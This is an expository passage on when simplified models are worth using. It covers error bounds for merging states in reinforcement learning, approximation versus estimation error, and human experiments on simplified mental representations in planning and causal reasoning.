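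Weaker tests allow more merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world whose states record the agent's x and y coordinates, a color and a counter. The agent can change the color or the counter at any location, but is penalized for doing so. If the color and the counter can each take ten values, the full model has 100 states for every location. The counter affects no rewards, so the third test removes it and leaves ten states per location. The color affects only the penalty for changing the color, so the fourth test removes the color too and leaves one state per location. The fifth test also removes the y coordinate, and planning with x alone then gives a suboptimal policy.

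To apply any of the last three tests directly, an agent needs to know something about optimal behavior, which it usually learns only by solving the full task. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra work when the agent can solve a few sample tasks and then ignore the same variables in many related ones.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact tests are of little use when every state is slightly different. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) generated a random task with 100 states and found that no two had equal optimal action values, so the test could not merge any. They therefore allowed differences of up to a small amount e and analyzed four versions of the test. For each, they derived an upper bound on how much value the agent can lose, from any starting state, by following the merged model's best policy in the real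 task.

| What must agree to within e | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values | 2e/(1 − g)² |
| Rewards and transition probabilities | 2e(1 + g(N − 1))/(1 − g)³ |
| Each action's share of the total optimal action value | 2e(A/(1 − g) + k)/(1 − g)² |
| The same shares, with each value x replaced by eˣ | 2e(A/(1 − g) + ek + k)/(1 − g)² |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of states in the full model, and A is the number of actions. (In eˣ, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The last two tests compare each action's value with the total for its state. Their bounds also assume that the totals of merged states differ by at most k times e.

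The proof of the first bound has three steps:

1. Averaging over states whose action values differ by up to e can put a value wrong by e. The same error can recur at every later step, discounted each time, so the merged model's action values are wrong by at most e + ge + g²e + ..., which adds up to e/(1 − g).
2. The merged model may overrate a bad action by this amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. The agent can therefore pick an action that is worse than the best by up to 2e/(1 − g).
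3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − g again, which gives 2e/(1 − g)².

For the other three, Abel and colleagues argue that states passing the test must also have similar action values, and then apply the first bound. As a result, the second bound is informative only when states match very closely. With 100 states and g = 0.95, their rewards and transition probabilities must agree to within about 0.000013.

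The argument for the last bound has a gap, because it approximates eˣ by 1 + x, which is accurate only when x is near zero. At g = 0.95, action values can be as high as 20. Suppose three actions are worth 20, 0 and 15 in one state, and 20, 15 and 0 in another. These states pass the test at e = 0.01 with k = 0, since no action's share differs by more than 0.007. According to the proof, their action values should differ by at most 0.6, but the values of the second and third actions each differ by 15.

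### What the bound says about real losses

At a discount of 0.95, an agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step collects a total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If merged states have optimal action values within 0.01 of each other, the first bound is 2 × 0.01/0.05² = 8, so the merged model's policy loses at most 8 of the possible 20. At a discount of 0.99, the possible total is 100 but the bound is 200, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

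The first bound is useful only if e is less than (1 − g)/2. At a discount of 0.95, this limit is 0.025, or about an eighth of one percent of the largest possible total. The further ahead an agent plans, the more alike states must be before the bound justifies merging them.

A bound covers the worst task that passes the test and the worst starting state, however rare, so a high bound is not evidence that the actual loss is high. Merging the icy and dry states of the bridge combines action values of 10 and −100, which differ by 110. For a single choice g is 0, so the bound is 220. A driver who averages over a 2% chance of ice and then meets an icy bridge loses 106, but the decision loss, which is an average over all trips, is only 2.12.

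Abel and colleagues tested the first kind of merging on five simulated tasks at a discount of 0.95. They solved each task, merged states with similar optimal action values, and measured how well the merged model's best policy did in the original task. In a 626-state task where a taxi delivers passengers, setting e between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss, although the bound on the loss at those settings is between 16 and 20. With a larger e, performance fell sharply, apparently because the merged model had lost a detail the taxi needed to complete deliveries. In the random task, the loss grew gradually because many policies were nearly as good as the best. Because the researchers solved every task first, their experiments show how much merging is possible, but not how an agent with limited computation could find the right groups.

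Some tasks come close to the worst case. In *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, Van Roy (2006) studies an agent that assigns one value to all the states in a group, then uses these values to look one real step ahead. If the optimal values of the states in each group differ by at most e, Van Roy's bound on the loss works out to 2ge/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor. For g = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the bound is 7.6. Van Roy constructs a task whose loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound.

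With these numbers, the task works roughly as follows. In state 1, the agent stays put with no penalty. In state 2, it can move to state 1 with no penalty or take a penalty to stay. Each remaining odd-numbered state leads to state 1 with a penalty of 0.01, and each remaining even-numbered state leads to state 2 with a reward of 0.01. The agent merges all the odd states into one group and all the even states into another.

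If there are many states, nearly all the odd ones charge 0.01 and lead to another odd state. The merged model therefore predicts a charge of 0.01 at every step forever, which comes to 0.2 after discounting. It also predicts that the even states will keep paying out, for a total of 0.2. In state 2, the agent will therefore pay a fee of up to 0.38 at every step to avoid a state that would charge it nothing. Its total loss can approach 7.6.

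The model goes wrong because it gives every state equal weight, although the agent spends almost all its time in states 1 and 2. The right weights are the frequencies with which the agent visits each state. Van Roy proves a much lower bound on the loss of an agent that uses these weights. With the same numbers, that loss, averaged over the states the agent visits, is at most 0.19. But the frequencies depend on the agent's policy, which depends on the values it computes using those frequencies. Suitable weights may not exist, and Van Roy knew of no method guaranteed to find them when they do.

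Better mathematics can make some error bounds less pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the related problem of how much an inaccurate model can distort value estimates. They show that earlier bounds become uninformative at high discount factors because of how they treat compounding errors, and they prove the tightest possible bound. However, *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that most ways of merging states lack theoretical tools for checking whether they preserve the best policy, especially when an algorithm learns the groups.

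### When a coarse model beats a correct fine one

So far the full model's probabilities and rewards have been known. An agent that has to estimate them from experience can also get the estimates wrong, and merging states reduces this error. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that an agent that merges states learns faster because it has more data for each merged state, but that without a bound on the loss it can end up arbitrarily worse off.

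Suppose a driver has 64 records of past trips and wants to predict whether the bridge will be congested. Each record includes six yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was rush hour and whether it was a school day. These facts have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so the driver has one record per combination on average. If every combination is equally likely, about 23 of them will have no records.

Suppose all the combinations are equally common and the records cover them evenly. During rush hour, the bridge is congested 80% of the time in three quarters of the combinations and 40% of the time in the rest. Outside rush hour, the figures are 20% and 60%. One driver uses all six facts and predicts whatever happened more often in that combination. Another looks only at whether it is rush hour.

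| Number of records | Correct using all six facts | Correct using rush hour only |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 70% |
| 192 | 69% | 70% |
| 320 | 71% | 70% |
| 576 | 73% | 70% |
| 1,600 | 74% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 70% |

The six-fact model can represent every true probability, but with 64 records the driver who uses it does worse, because one trip per case is weak evidence about what usually happens. The other driver has 32 records for each of two cases and almost always learns the right rule for both. The rush-hour records already include the effects of the other five facts in the right proportions, so this driver averages over them automatically.

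### Approximation error and estimation error

*Approximation error* is what an agent loses, even with unlimited data, because its model merges states that differ. In the example, the model that uses only rush hour loses five percentage points this way. *Estimation error* is what an agent loses because it has too little data to estimate its model accurately. With 64 records, the six-fact model loses eleven points to estimation error, and the rush-hour model loses almost none.

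Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for MDPs that adds the two together:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − g)² × (approximation + estimation)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the terms are

approximation = r + g·t/(2(1 − g))

estimation = 1/(1 − g) × √(ln(2MA/d)/(2n))

Here r is the largest difference between a state's expected reward and that of its merged state, and t is the corresponding difference in transition probabilities, summed over all the merged states the agent could reach next. M is the number of merged states, A is the number of actions, and n is the smallest number of observations for any action in any merged state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − d.

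More data reduces the estimation term but leaves the approximation term unchanged. Four times as many observations cut the estimation term in half. The bound is therefore lower for a coarse model when there is little data, and lower for a finer one when there is enough. Merging 64 equally common states into two gives each merged state 32 times as much data, which reduces the estimation term by a factor of more than five.

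The bound is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much data an agent needs, for which it is far too loose. With 64 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, it becomes informative only after about 2.7 million observations of each action in each state.

An agent usually doesn't know the approximation error of its candidate models, and testing their policies on old data can waste much of that data. If the agent collected its data by choosing at random between two actions, a 20-step record helps to evaluate a given policy only if the policy would have chosen the same action at every step. This happens in about one in a million records.

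Jiang and colleagues propose a test for choosing between two models, one of which subdivides the states of the other. The agent first computes action values with the coarse model. It then recalculates each value with the fine model, using the rewards and next states in its data. If the largest change is at least twice the fine model's estimation error, the agent switches to the fine model. Otherwise the agent keeps the coarse model, because the change could be due to chance.

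Earlier proofs for methods of this type assumed that at least one of the candidate models was exactly right and that data were unlimited. The new test needs neither assumption. Its guarantee matches the bound for the better of the two models up to a factor that grows with the planning horizon. At a discount of 0.95 the factor is about 41, so the guarantee is weak in practice. The support for the method comes from proofs.

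Collecting more data does not always help. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) separates out another source of error, the policy the agent followed while collecting its data. If a driver records how crossings turn out on cold days but stays home on the coldest ones, the average for "cold" will make the bridge look too safe, however many trips the driver records.

### Higher stakes can favor a coarser rule

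Economists have used estimation error to explain why people follow simple rules when they could follow more detailed ones. *Coarse decision making and overfitting* (Al-Najjar and Pai, 2014) proposes a theory in which the decision-maker could use a fine rule but chooses a coarse one to avoid *overfitting*, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. How coarse the rule is depends mainly on how much data the decision-maker has.

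With a fixed representation cost, higher stakes favor more detail. A driver who loses 2.12 per trip by leaving out ice should not include it if doing so costs 3, but if every payoff doubles, the loss rises to 4.24 and the driver should include it. Al-Najjar and Pai find that the opposite can also happen, with a decision-maker choosing a coarser rule as the stakes increase.

The bound from Jiang and colleagues shows one way this could happen. Doubling every payoff doubles both kinds of error, so the comparison between models doesn't change. But an agent with more to lose may also want a more reliable guarantee. Suppose it has 100 observations of each of two actions in each of 64 states, and is considering merging the 64 states into two. Raising its confidence level from 95% to 99.99% adds nearly five times as much to the fine model's estimation term as to the coarse model's. Higher stakes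 can also have the opposite effect if they lead the agent to collect more data before deciding.

Some evidence from financial markets fits the idea that people make finer distinctions where they have more experience. *Coarse categories in a complex world* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2026) studies how share prices react when companies announce earnings above or below expectations. Prices respond more sensitively to surprises of a size that has been common in the past. Investors also appear to rely more on broad categories, such as good news and bad news, when a stock is hard to value. Limited data could explain both findings, but so could limited mental effort, since familiar cases are also easier to think about.

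### Less-is-more effects

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can make people's judgments more accurate as well as easier, which is known as a *less-is-more effect*. One of his main examples is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options scores higher on some measure. A person checks cues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might first check whether either is a capital. If only one is, they choose it and ignore the other cues.

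Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues, on 20 real-world data sets. On the data used to fit them, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, because regression had partly fitted chance patterns that did not recur.

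This does not show that ignoring cues is best. Giving uncertain information less weight is usually better than ignoring it. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love treat simple rules and full regression as opposite ends of a range of methods, and find that methods in between do best.

The congestion example works the same way. With 192 records, there are three for each of the 64 combinations of facts. A driver who follows the rush-hour rule except where all three records contradict it is right 70.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the rule alone and 68.6% for following the majority of records in each combination. But the driver has to keep track of all 64 combinations to gain less than one percentage point over the rule, so the rule alone may be better once representation cost is included.

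Simple rules also depend on choosing the right cue. In the example, a driver who tracked a fact unrelated to congestion would be right only half the time. People have to learn which cue to trust from past data or from someone else. Comparisons that count only the cues a rule uses can leave out the effort of learning which cues to use.

Leaving out information also cannot improve the choices of an agent that knows the true probabilities and always picks the best act, unlike the observer who guessed about Mary's bicycle from one random sample. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a single mistake about ice loses 106. If the chance of ice is 2%, there is a 27% chance that 64 records include no icy day, and a driver would then learn nothing about ice from either a coarse or a fine model.

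## What people leave out when they plan

When people plan, they seem to use far less detail than they can see. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people keep the same details a resource-rational planner would. Earlier research mostly assumed that people have the whole task in mind and save effort by considering fewer sequences of actions. In the theory of *value-guided construal*, people save effort by simplifying the task itself. A *construal* is the subset of a task's details that a planner represents on one occasion.

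### How the theory scores a construal

The theory treats a task as a collection of cause-effect relations. In a living room, for example, walking into the couch stops you, and pulling the coffee table moves it. Each relation i assigns a number φᵢ between 0 and 1 to every possible move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. A construal c is a subset of these relations, and the planner multiplies their numbers to predict what each action will do:

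P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), multiplied over the relations in c

The sign ∝ means the planner rescales the results to sum to 1. The possible states, actions and payoffs are the same as in the real task.

The planner works out the best plan for the simplified task, then follows it in the real one. Someone who thinks about the coffee table but not the couch may plan to pull the table backwards, and then trip over the couch. Ho and colleagues define the *value of representation*, or VOR, as

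VOR(c) = U(plan from c) − number of relations in c

U is the value of following the plan in the real task. VOR is therefore a version of the general score for a smaller model, with a representation cost of 1 for each relation.

The researchers tested the theory with mazes in which each step carries a penalty of 1, the same as keeping an obstacle in mind. Suppose obstacle A blocks the direct route to the goal. Obstacle B blocks a 14-step detour to the left, but a 16-step detour to the right is open. Obstacle C is in a corner, away from all three routes. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 14.9 for taking 16 steps and 100 for never reaching the goal.

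| Obstacles in the construal | What the plan does in the real maze | U | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | goes straight and gets stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | goes left and gets stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | goes right and reaches the goal | −14.9 | −16.9 |
| A, B and C | goes right and reaches the goal | −14.9 | −17.9 |

The planner gets stuck because a fixed plan gives the same move every time the planner is in the same square. Adding obstacle A alone lowers the score, so an agent that considered obstacles one at a time would have no reason to include either. The best construal includes obstacle B even though the best route never goes near it.

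When a construal leaves out an obstacle, the planner treats its squares as open floor and doesn't allow for any chance of being blocked there. Leaving out obstacle C does no harm, but leaving out A or B ruins the plan. People make the same kind of omission when they neglect alternative causes.

### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 161 people used arrow keys to move a dot through 12 mazes. Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the center and seven obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces. After each maze, the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

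To predict these ratings, Ho and colleagues computed the VOR of every construal. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, so this meant planning a route 128 times for each maze. They assumed that people choose a construal with probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1). Under this rule, adding one useless obstacle makes a construal about 22,000 times less likely. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

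People reported more awareness of the obstacles that they should include under the theory. When the predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, reported awareness was 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.115 in another experiment, with 162 people, where the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance.

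People may misjudge what they were aware of, so the researchers also tested memory. They designed four *critical mazes* containing obstacles like B, which affect the choice of route but are far from the best route. After completing each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the predicted probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer and went with greater confidence.

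Participants might have remembered an obstacle because it was easy to notice or because they passed it, whether or not they had used it to plan. To check for this, two control groups did tasks that needed no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had spent planning, and pressed a key if a red dot appeared. Another group of 80 followed a trail of markers along the original participants' routes. Both groups then took the same memory test.

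After the researchers adjusted for the control groups' answers, the theory still predicted what the planners remembered. Its coefficient for accuracy fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. Its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, so much of the effect of planning on confidence may have come from seeing the maze or moving through it.

Ho and colleagues also tried to observe planning as it happened by hiding the obstacles and letting people reveal them one at a time with a mouse before moving. The 346 participants in these experiments were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the theory includes, and spent longer looking at them. But whether an obstacle matters depends on the rest of the maze, which participants had not yet seen in full, so they must have had some way of guessing where to look.

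### Rival explanations of the maze results

Differences in awareness could be a side effect of imagining possible routes. Someone who imagines one route after another will encounter some obstacles more often than others, even if they never simplify the maze. Ho and colleagues simulated two such search methods. Both tend to predict attention to obstacles near the start and in promising dead ends, whereas value-guided construal predicts attention to relevant obstacles wherever they are.

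They compared the theory with ten rival predictors. Two were the search methods, one was how close an obstacle was to a bottleneck in the maze, and another was how much it overlapped with the squares a person would cross if there were no obstacles. The other six were simpler measures, such as the obstacle's distance from the start or from the participant's path.

For each of nine measures of attention and memory, the researchers fitted a statistical model with all the predictors and then removed them one at a time. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit most on some measures and second most on the rest. The best model with only two predictors always included it. The theory therefore explains something that the rivals miss.

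This does not explain how people find a good construal. Planning 128 routes to decide which obstacles to consider takes much more work than planning one route with all seven. Ho and colleagues say their calculation is not meant to describe the mental process, and VOR does not include the effort of choosing a construal. Later researchers who reanalyzed the same data proposed that people may add obstacles only when an imagined route runs into them.

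### Which causes people keep

The maze planner deletes obstacles, but people also simplify by averaging. In their 2024 experiments on compressed causal models, Kinney and Lombrozo gave people the results of invented studies and asked which causes were worth mentioning. In one example, an insect often develops blue wings if its larvae grow in a warm tank, and humidity may also make a difference. Someone can leave out humidity by averaging the humid and dry results and saying that warm tanks cause blue wings.

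To measure how much this leaves out, Kinney and Lombrozo calculate how much information the causes give about the effect:

I(C; E) = Σ q(c) · Σ p(e | do(c)) · log₂[p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

Here q(c) is the probability of setting the causes to c, and do(c) means setting them deliberately instead of observing them. The sums run over all settings c and all possible effects e. The information lost is I with all the causes minus I with only the remaining causes.

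In the first experiment, 450 people rated how good it would be to include statements in a summary of the results. In warm, dry tanks, 70% of the insects developed blue wings, compared with 1% in cold tanks. The researchers varied the percentage for warm, humid tanks.

| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Average for warm tanks | Information lost by omitting humidity | People who rated the shorter statement higher |
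|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 bits | 36% |
| 85% | 77.5% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 98% | 84% | 0.06 bits | 10% |

The last column compares "warm tank" with "warm, humid tank". On average, people preferred the shorter statement when humidity made no difference and the longer one when it made a large difference. But most people did not rate the shorter statement higher even when humidity made no difference, so any general preference for simplicity was mild.

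The theory that people prefer the cause that makes the greatest difference to the probability of the effect could also explain these ratings. Kinney and Lombrozo therefore ran a further experiment with 458 people, using results for which the two theories make different predictions. The ratings followed the amount of information lost.

Another experiment tested whether people also consider what the information is worth. Participants imagined choosing headache medicines for a pharmacy. In one version, type-1 Reptol helped 98% of patients, type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and two types of Psylo helped only 1%. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, and others any that helped at least 80%.

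Ignoring the type of each medicine loses 0.06 bits in both cases. With the 50% threshold, it causes no mistakes, because both types of Reptol pass and both types of Psylo fail. With the 80% threshold, someone who ignores the type must either accept both types of Reptol or reject both, and will be wrong about one of the four medicines. If each correct decision is worth 1, the decision loss averages 0.25 per medicine. Kinney and Lombrozo call this the *value of lost information*.

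The 372 participants rated "Reptol" and "type-1 Reptol" about equally when the type did not affect the decision. When it did, they preferred the statement that named the type, and the preference was stronger when omitting the type lost more information. The results were similar when the researchers included another 408 people they had excluded for failing comprehension checks.

People might choose a short statement because it is easier for someone else to read, even if they remember more themselves. In the next experiment, 400 people wrote down what they had learned without being able to look back at the data. More of them distinguished between the types when the distinction affected their decisions. When it didn't, more wrote that Reptol works whichever type it is. But people who wrote this still remembered that there were two types, and summaries that left out type entirely were not significantly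 more common. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people had dropped the variable from memory.

### What people forget after learning a rule

An experiment with a surprise memory test gives better evidence of this. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed people a machine that turns on when certain objects are on it. The objects were a black cube, a white cube, a black cylinder and a white cylinder. For some participants only shape mattered, so both cubes turned the machine on, while for others only color mattered. After 16 rounds of predicting whether the machine was on, participants had to pick out the picture they had just seen.

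Only about 45% chose the right picture. Another 30% chose the object that matched it only in the feature that mattered. If shape mattered and the last object was a black cube, for example, they chose the white cube. In one version, participants did not find out whether their last prediction was right, and this mistake was significantly more common than the opposite one, choosing the black cylinder. In a version that did tell them, the difference was slightly too small to be significant.

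People who had seen only two rounds remembered better. When the last object had turned the machine on, 75% of them chose correctly, compared with 47% to 52% of those who had seen 16 rounds. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer earlier pictures to confuse with the last one could explain this. But when both shape and color mattered, the figure was 77% even after 16 rounds. So the number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, and people apparently remembered color better when they needed it.

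In two further experiments, participants predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. Shin and colleagues then asked them exactly where it would stop. People usually knew which side of the line it would end up on, but made systematic errors about its exact position. The experiments show that simplifying leads to errors when the question changes, but they do not directly show its benefits, such as faster learning.

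### Working out what someone ignored

If people choose construals in a predictable way, an observer may be able to infer from their actions what they were ignoring. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues developed a method for doing this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). They assume that people tend to choose construals with a high VOR, but also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of objects. For example, someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while a driver from southern California may not.

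The method gives each kind of object a weight, which is positive if the driver tends to notice it and negative if the driver tends to ignore it. The probability of a construal C is then

P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + Σ weight × number of objects of that kind in C)

For each possible set of weights, the observer calculates how likely the person's actions would be, averaging over all the construals the person might have used. The best estimate is the set that makes the actions most likely.

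Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100, so a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring parked cars will still nearly always include one in the plan if it is in the way. A driver with a somewhat stronger habit will do the same, so the two are hard to tell apart. The method is therefore least informative about a habit when the danger is obvious enough to override it.

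A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from what they do. It usually assumes that they understand the situation fully and accurately, so a driver who doesn't notice ice may appear to like driving on it. The researchers tested this on 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They fitted a model that could give the driver an extra reward for crossing ice, but it did not reproduce the behavior well. The fitted driver was more erratic and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver largely avoided one of them.

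They then used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each simulated driver paid attention to only one other vehicle. In a highway scene, a driver who saw only the vehicle ahead drove around it, much as a driver who saw all the traffic did. A driver who saw only a vehicle behind drove straight on and crashed. They also simulated 215 drivers with different habits and reliably recovered each driver's habits from 80 short trips, or about 12 minutes of driving.

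The tests used the same theory to simulate the drivers' behavior and to interpret it, and the method was given what the drivers valued. No people took part. The results show that the method can identify what drivers ignore if they choose construals as the theory predicts, but not whether real drivers choose them that way.

### Can almost any behavior look rational?

Value-guided construal faces the usual objection to resource-rational explanations, that researchers can adjust the assumed limits of the mind to fit almost any behavior. Suppose including an obstacle in a construal would save someone half a step on average. Leaving it out is optimal if the penalty for representing each obstacle is equivalent to 1 step, but including it is optimal if the penalty is 0.3 steps. A researcher who chooses the penalty after seeing what the person did can explain either result.

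The objection applies more to the claim that people are rational than to the method. To find out what people's limits are, researchers can assume that people use their resources well. But a good fit under this assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true.

In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, their reply to commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance that helps researchers understand how mental processes work, why these differ between people and change over time, and how people could improve them. This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't support the stronger claim by Ho and colleagues that people optimally balance a construal's complexity against its usefulness. To support that claim, researchers would need to make predictions that they cannot adjust afterwards.

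Some of the maze predictions meet this requirement. Ho and colleagues registered them in advance, with a penalty of 1 per obstacle and a fixed amount of randomness. The prediction that people will remember relevant obstacles far from their route also barely depends on the exact penalty. In the maze with obstacles A, B and C, the best construal contains A and B for any penalty per obstacle from just above 0 to about 42.

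For the same reason, remembering B is weak evidence that people strike the best balance between an obstacle's usefulness and the effort of representing it. Someone who kept every obstacle that affected the route, whatever the effort, would remember B too. A stricter test would need obstacles whose usefulness only just justifies that effort, or just fails to.

The objection also applies to the closest matches between the theory and the data. For these, the researchers used a version of the model in which people can change their construal as they plan different parts of a route. They tried 300 combinations of four noise settings and kept the best one for each measure, so the settings could differ between measures. The resulting model explained between 30% and 87% of the variation between obstacles.

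Researchers can also avoid the objection by setting the representation cost themselves. In the last of their six main experiments, Kinney and Lombrozo had 202 people play a game in which mushrooms and flowers restored health by different amounts. Players saw a table of these amounts and then bought a note card to use later. The simple card showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers, while the detailed card ranked all five remedies. The simple card cost 100 coins, and the detailed one cost either 100 or 120.

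As predicted, fewer people bought the detailed card when it cost more, and more people bought it when the remedies within each group differed widely. In another version of the experiment, price again had an effect, but the amount of valuable information the simple card left out had no significant effect.

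## Finding a good small model without solving the large one

To work out exactly what a coarse model loses, an agent has to solve the full model, which is the work the coarse model was supposed to save. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this a paradox, because searching for the best construal takes more computation than including every object from the start. In a maze with 20 obstacles, scoring every construal would mean planning more than a million routes.

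Finding everything relevant before reasoning about it doesn't solve the problem, because the relevant part of an agent's knowledge can itself be too large to use, as Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) point out in *The Causal Frame Problem*. For the weather forecaster in Icard and Goodman's example, every past day is relevant. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that they calculate their scores from a "god's eye" point of view, which an agent choosing its own model doesn't have.

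### Pricing the next refinement

An agent can start with a very small model and ask whether the next detail is worth adding. Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision Model Refinement*, distinguish three kinds of refinement. Quantitative refinement makes the probabilities or utilities more accurate. Conceptual refinement adds new acts or defines existing states or acts in more detail, such as by splitting "rain" into "drizzle" and "downpour". Structural refinement changes the dependencies among variables, such as by adding wind speed to help predict rain.

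The net value of a refinement is

E[max EV′(a)] − max E[EV′(a)] − cost

Each maximum is over the acts a, and EV′(a) is the expected utility of act a after the refinement. The agent doesn't know EV′(a) yet, but it can calculate the net value if it has a rough idea of how likely its possible values are. The cost includes the effort of refining the model and the extra computation needed to use it.

Poh and Horvitz give the example of a host deciding where to hold a party.

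| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The host thinks the chance of rain is 40%, which makes the party worth 0.61 indoors and 0.60 outdoors. More thought could improve this estimate, and the host expects the new figure to be between 30% and 50%, with every value in that range equally likely. Outdoors is better if the chance of rain is below 39.1%. The new figure has a 45% chance of being that low, and moving the party outdoors would then gain 0.05 on average, so refining the estimate is worth about 0.023. (Poh and Horvitz get 0.0224 because they put the dividing line at 38%.) If the new figure were certain to stay above 39.1%, refining the estimate would be worth nothing, however inaccurate the current one is.

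They also consider splitting rain into drizzle and downpour. In that version the party is worth 0.62 outdoors and 0.61 indoors, and thinking about drizzle can change these figures by at most 0.01 and 0.02. The split is then worth only about 0.0008. (The paper gives 0.3008, which must be a mistake, since neither location can be worth more than 0.63.)

Sometimes the agent can reject a refinement without estimating its results because, according to Poh and Horvitz, no structural refinement can be worth more than perfect information. A host who knew the weather in advance could expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.868, which is 0.258 more than the 0.61 available now. The host can therefore ignore wind speed, or any other predictor of rain, if the effort of including it would outweigh a gain of 0.258.

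Their simplest procedure is to make the refinement with the highest net value, recalculate, and continue until no refinement has a positive net value. *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models*, by Poh, Fehling and Horvitz, applies a similar procedure to an agent's concepts. The agent can also make its concepts more abstract, and after each change it decides whether to keep changing them or act.

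It is hard to know what a refinement is likely to reveal. Poh and Horvitz suggest asking experienced analysts, or having an automated system keep statistics on how past refinements turned out. They had not tested their method on real decisions when they wrote. The method also can't identify options a host hasn't thought of, such as renting a tent.

### Details that are useful only together

Considering refinements one at a time can fail completely. Suppose two lights are each independently red or green with equal probability. One act pays 1 if the lights match, and another pays 1 if they differ. Including a light in the model costs 0.1.

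| Lights in the model | Expected payoff | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent that knows the color of one light can still only guess whether the other matches it. If the agent adds lights one at a time, and only when the next one improves the score, it will never add any. The same thing happened with obstacles A and B in the maze. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls signals like these *informational complements*. When the task is to estimate a probability and the penalty is the squared error, each signal alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1/4.

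Ordinary evidence can have the same effect. At a 2% chance of ice, the driver crosses the bridge, and should switch to the road only if the chance rises above 3.6%. Suppose two warning signs each appear on 60% of icy days and 40% of dry days, independently of each other. Seeing one sign raises the chance of ice to 3%, so a driver who checks for only one will cross whether or not it appears, and checking is worth nothing. Seeing both raises the chance to 4.4%, and the driver takes the road. Checking for both is therefore worth 0.136 per trip.

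One-at-a-time search adds the most helpful observation at each step. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain that this achieves at least 63% of the highest possible value if each new observation helps less the more the agent already has. The value of information for a decision lacks this property of diminishing returns, even in simple models like the one with two warning signs, because an agent may need several observations before it has good reason to change its mind.

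The agent also cannot make a permanent list of which details to consider together. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the same two signals can be complements in one decision and substitutes in another, where each makes the other less useful. If the value of an act depends only on the color of the first light, the second light is irrelevant.

Poh and Horvitz suggest looking two steps ahead when no single refinement is worthwhile. This would solve the problem of the two lights, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty variables make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

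Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, propose a partial remedy that takes less computation, for choosing tests in medical expert systems. If no single test is worth its cost, the system ranks the tests by net value. It then evaluates the first two together, the first three, and so on down the list. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the system recommends the first test on the list and repeats the calculation once the result is in. With 20 tests, it evaluates only 20 groups instead of about a million.

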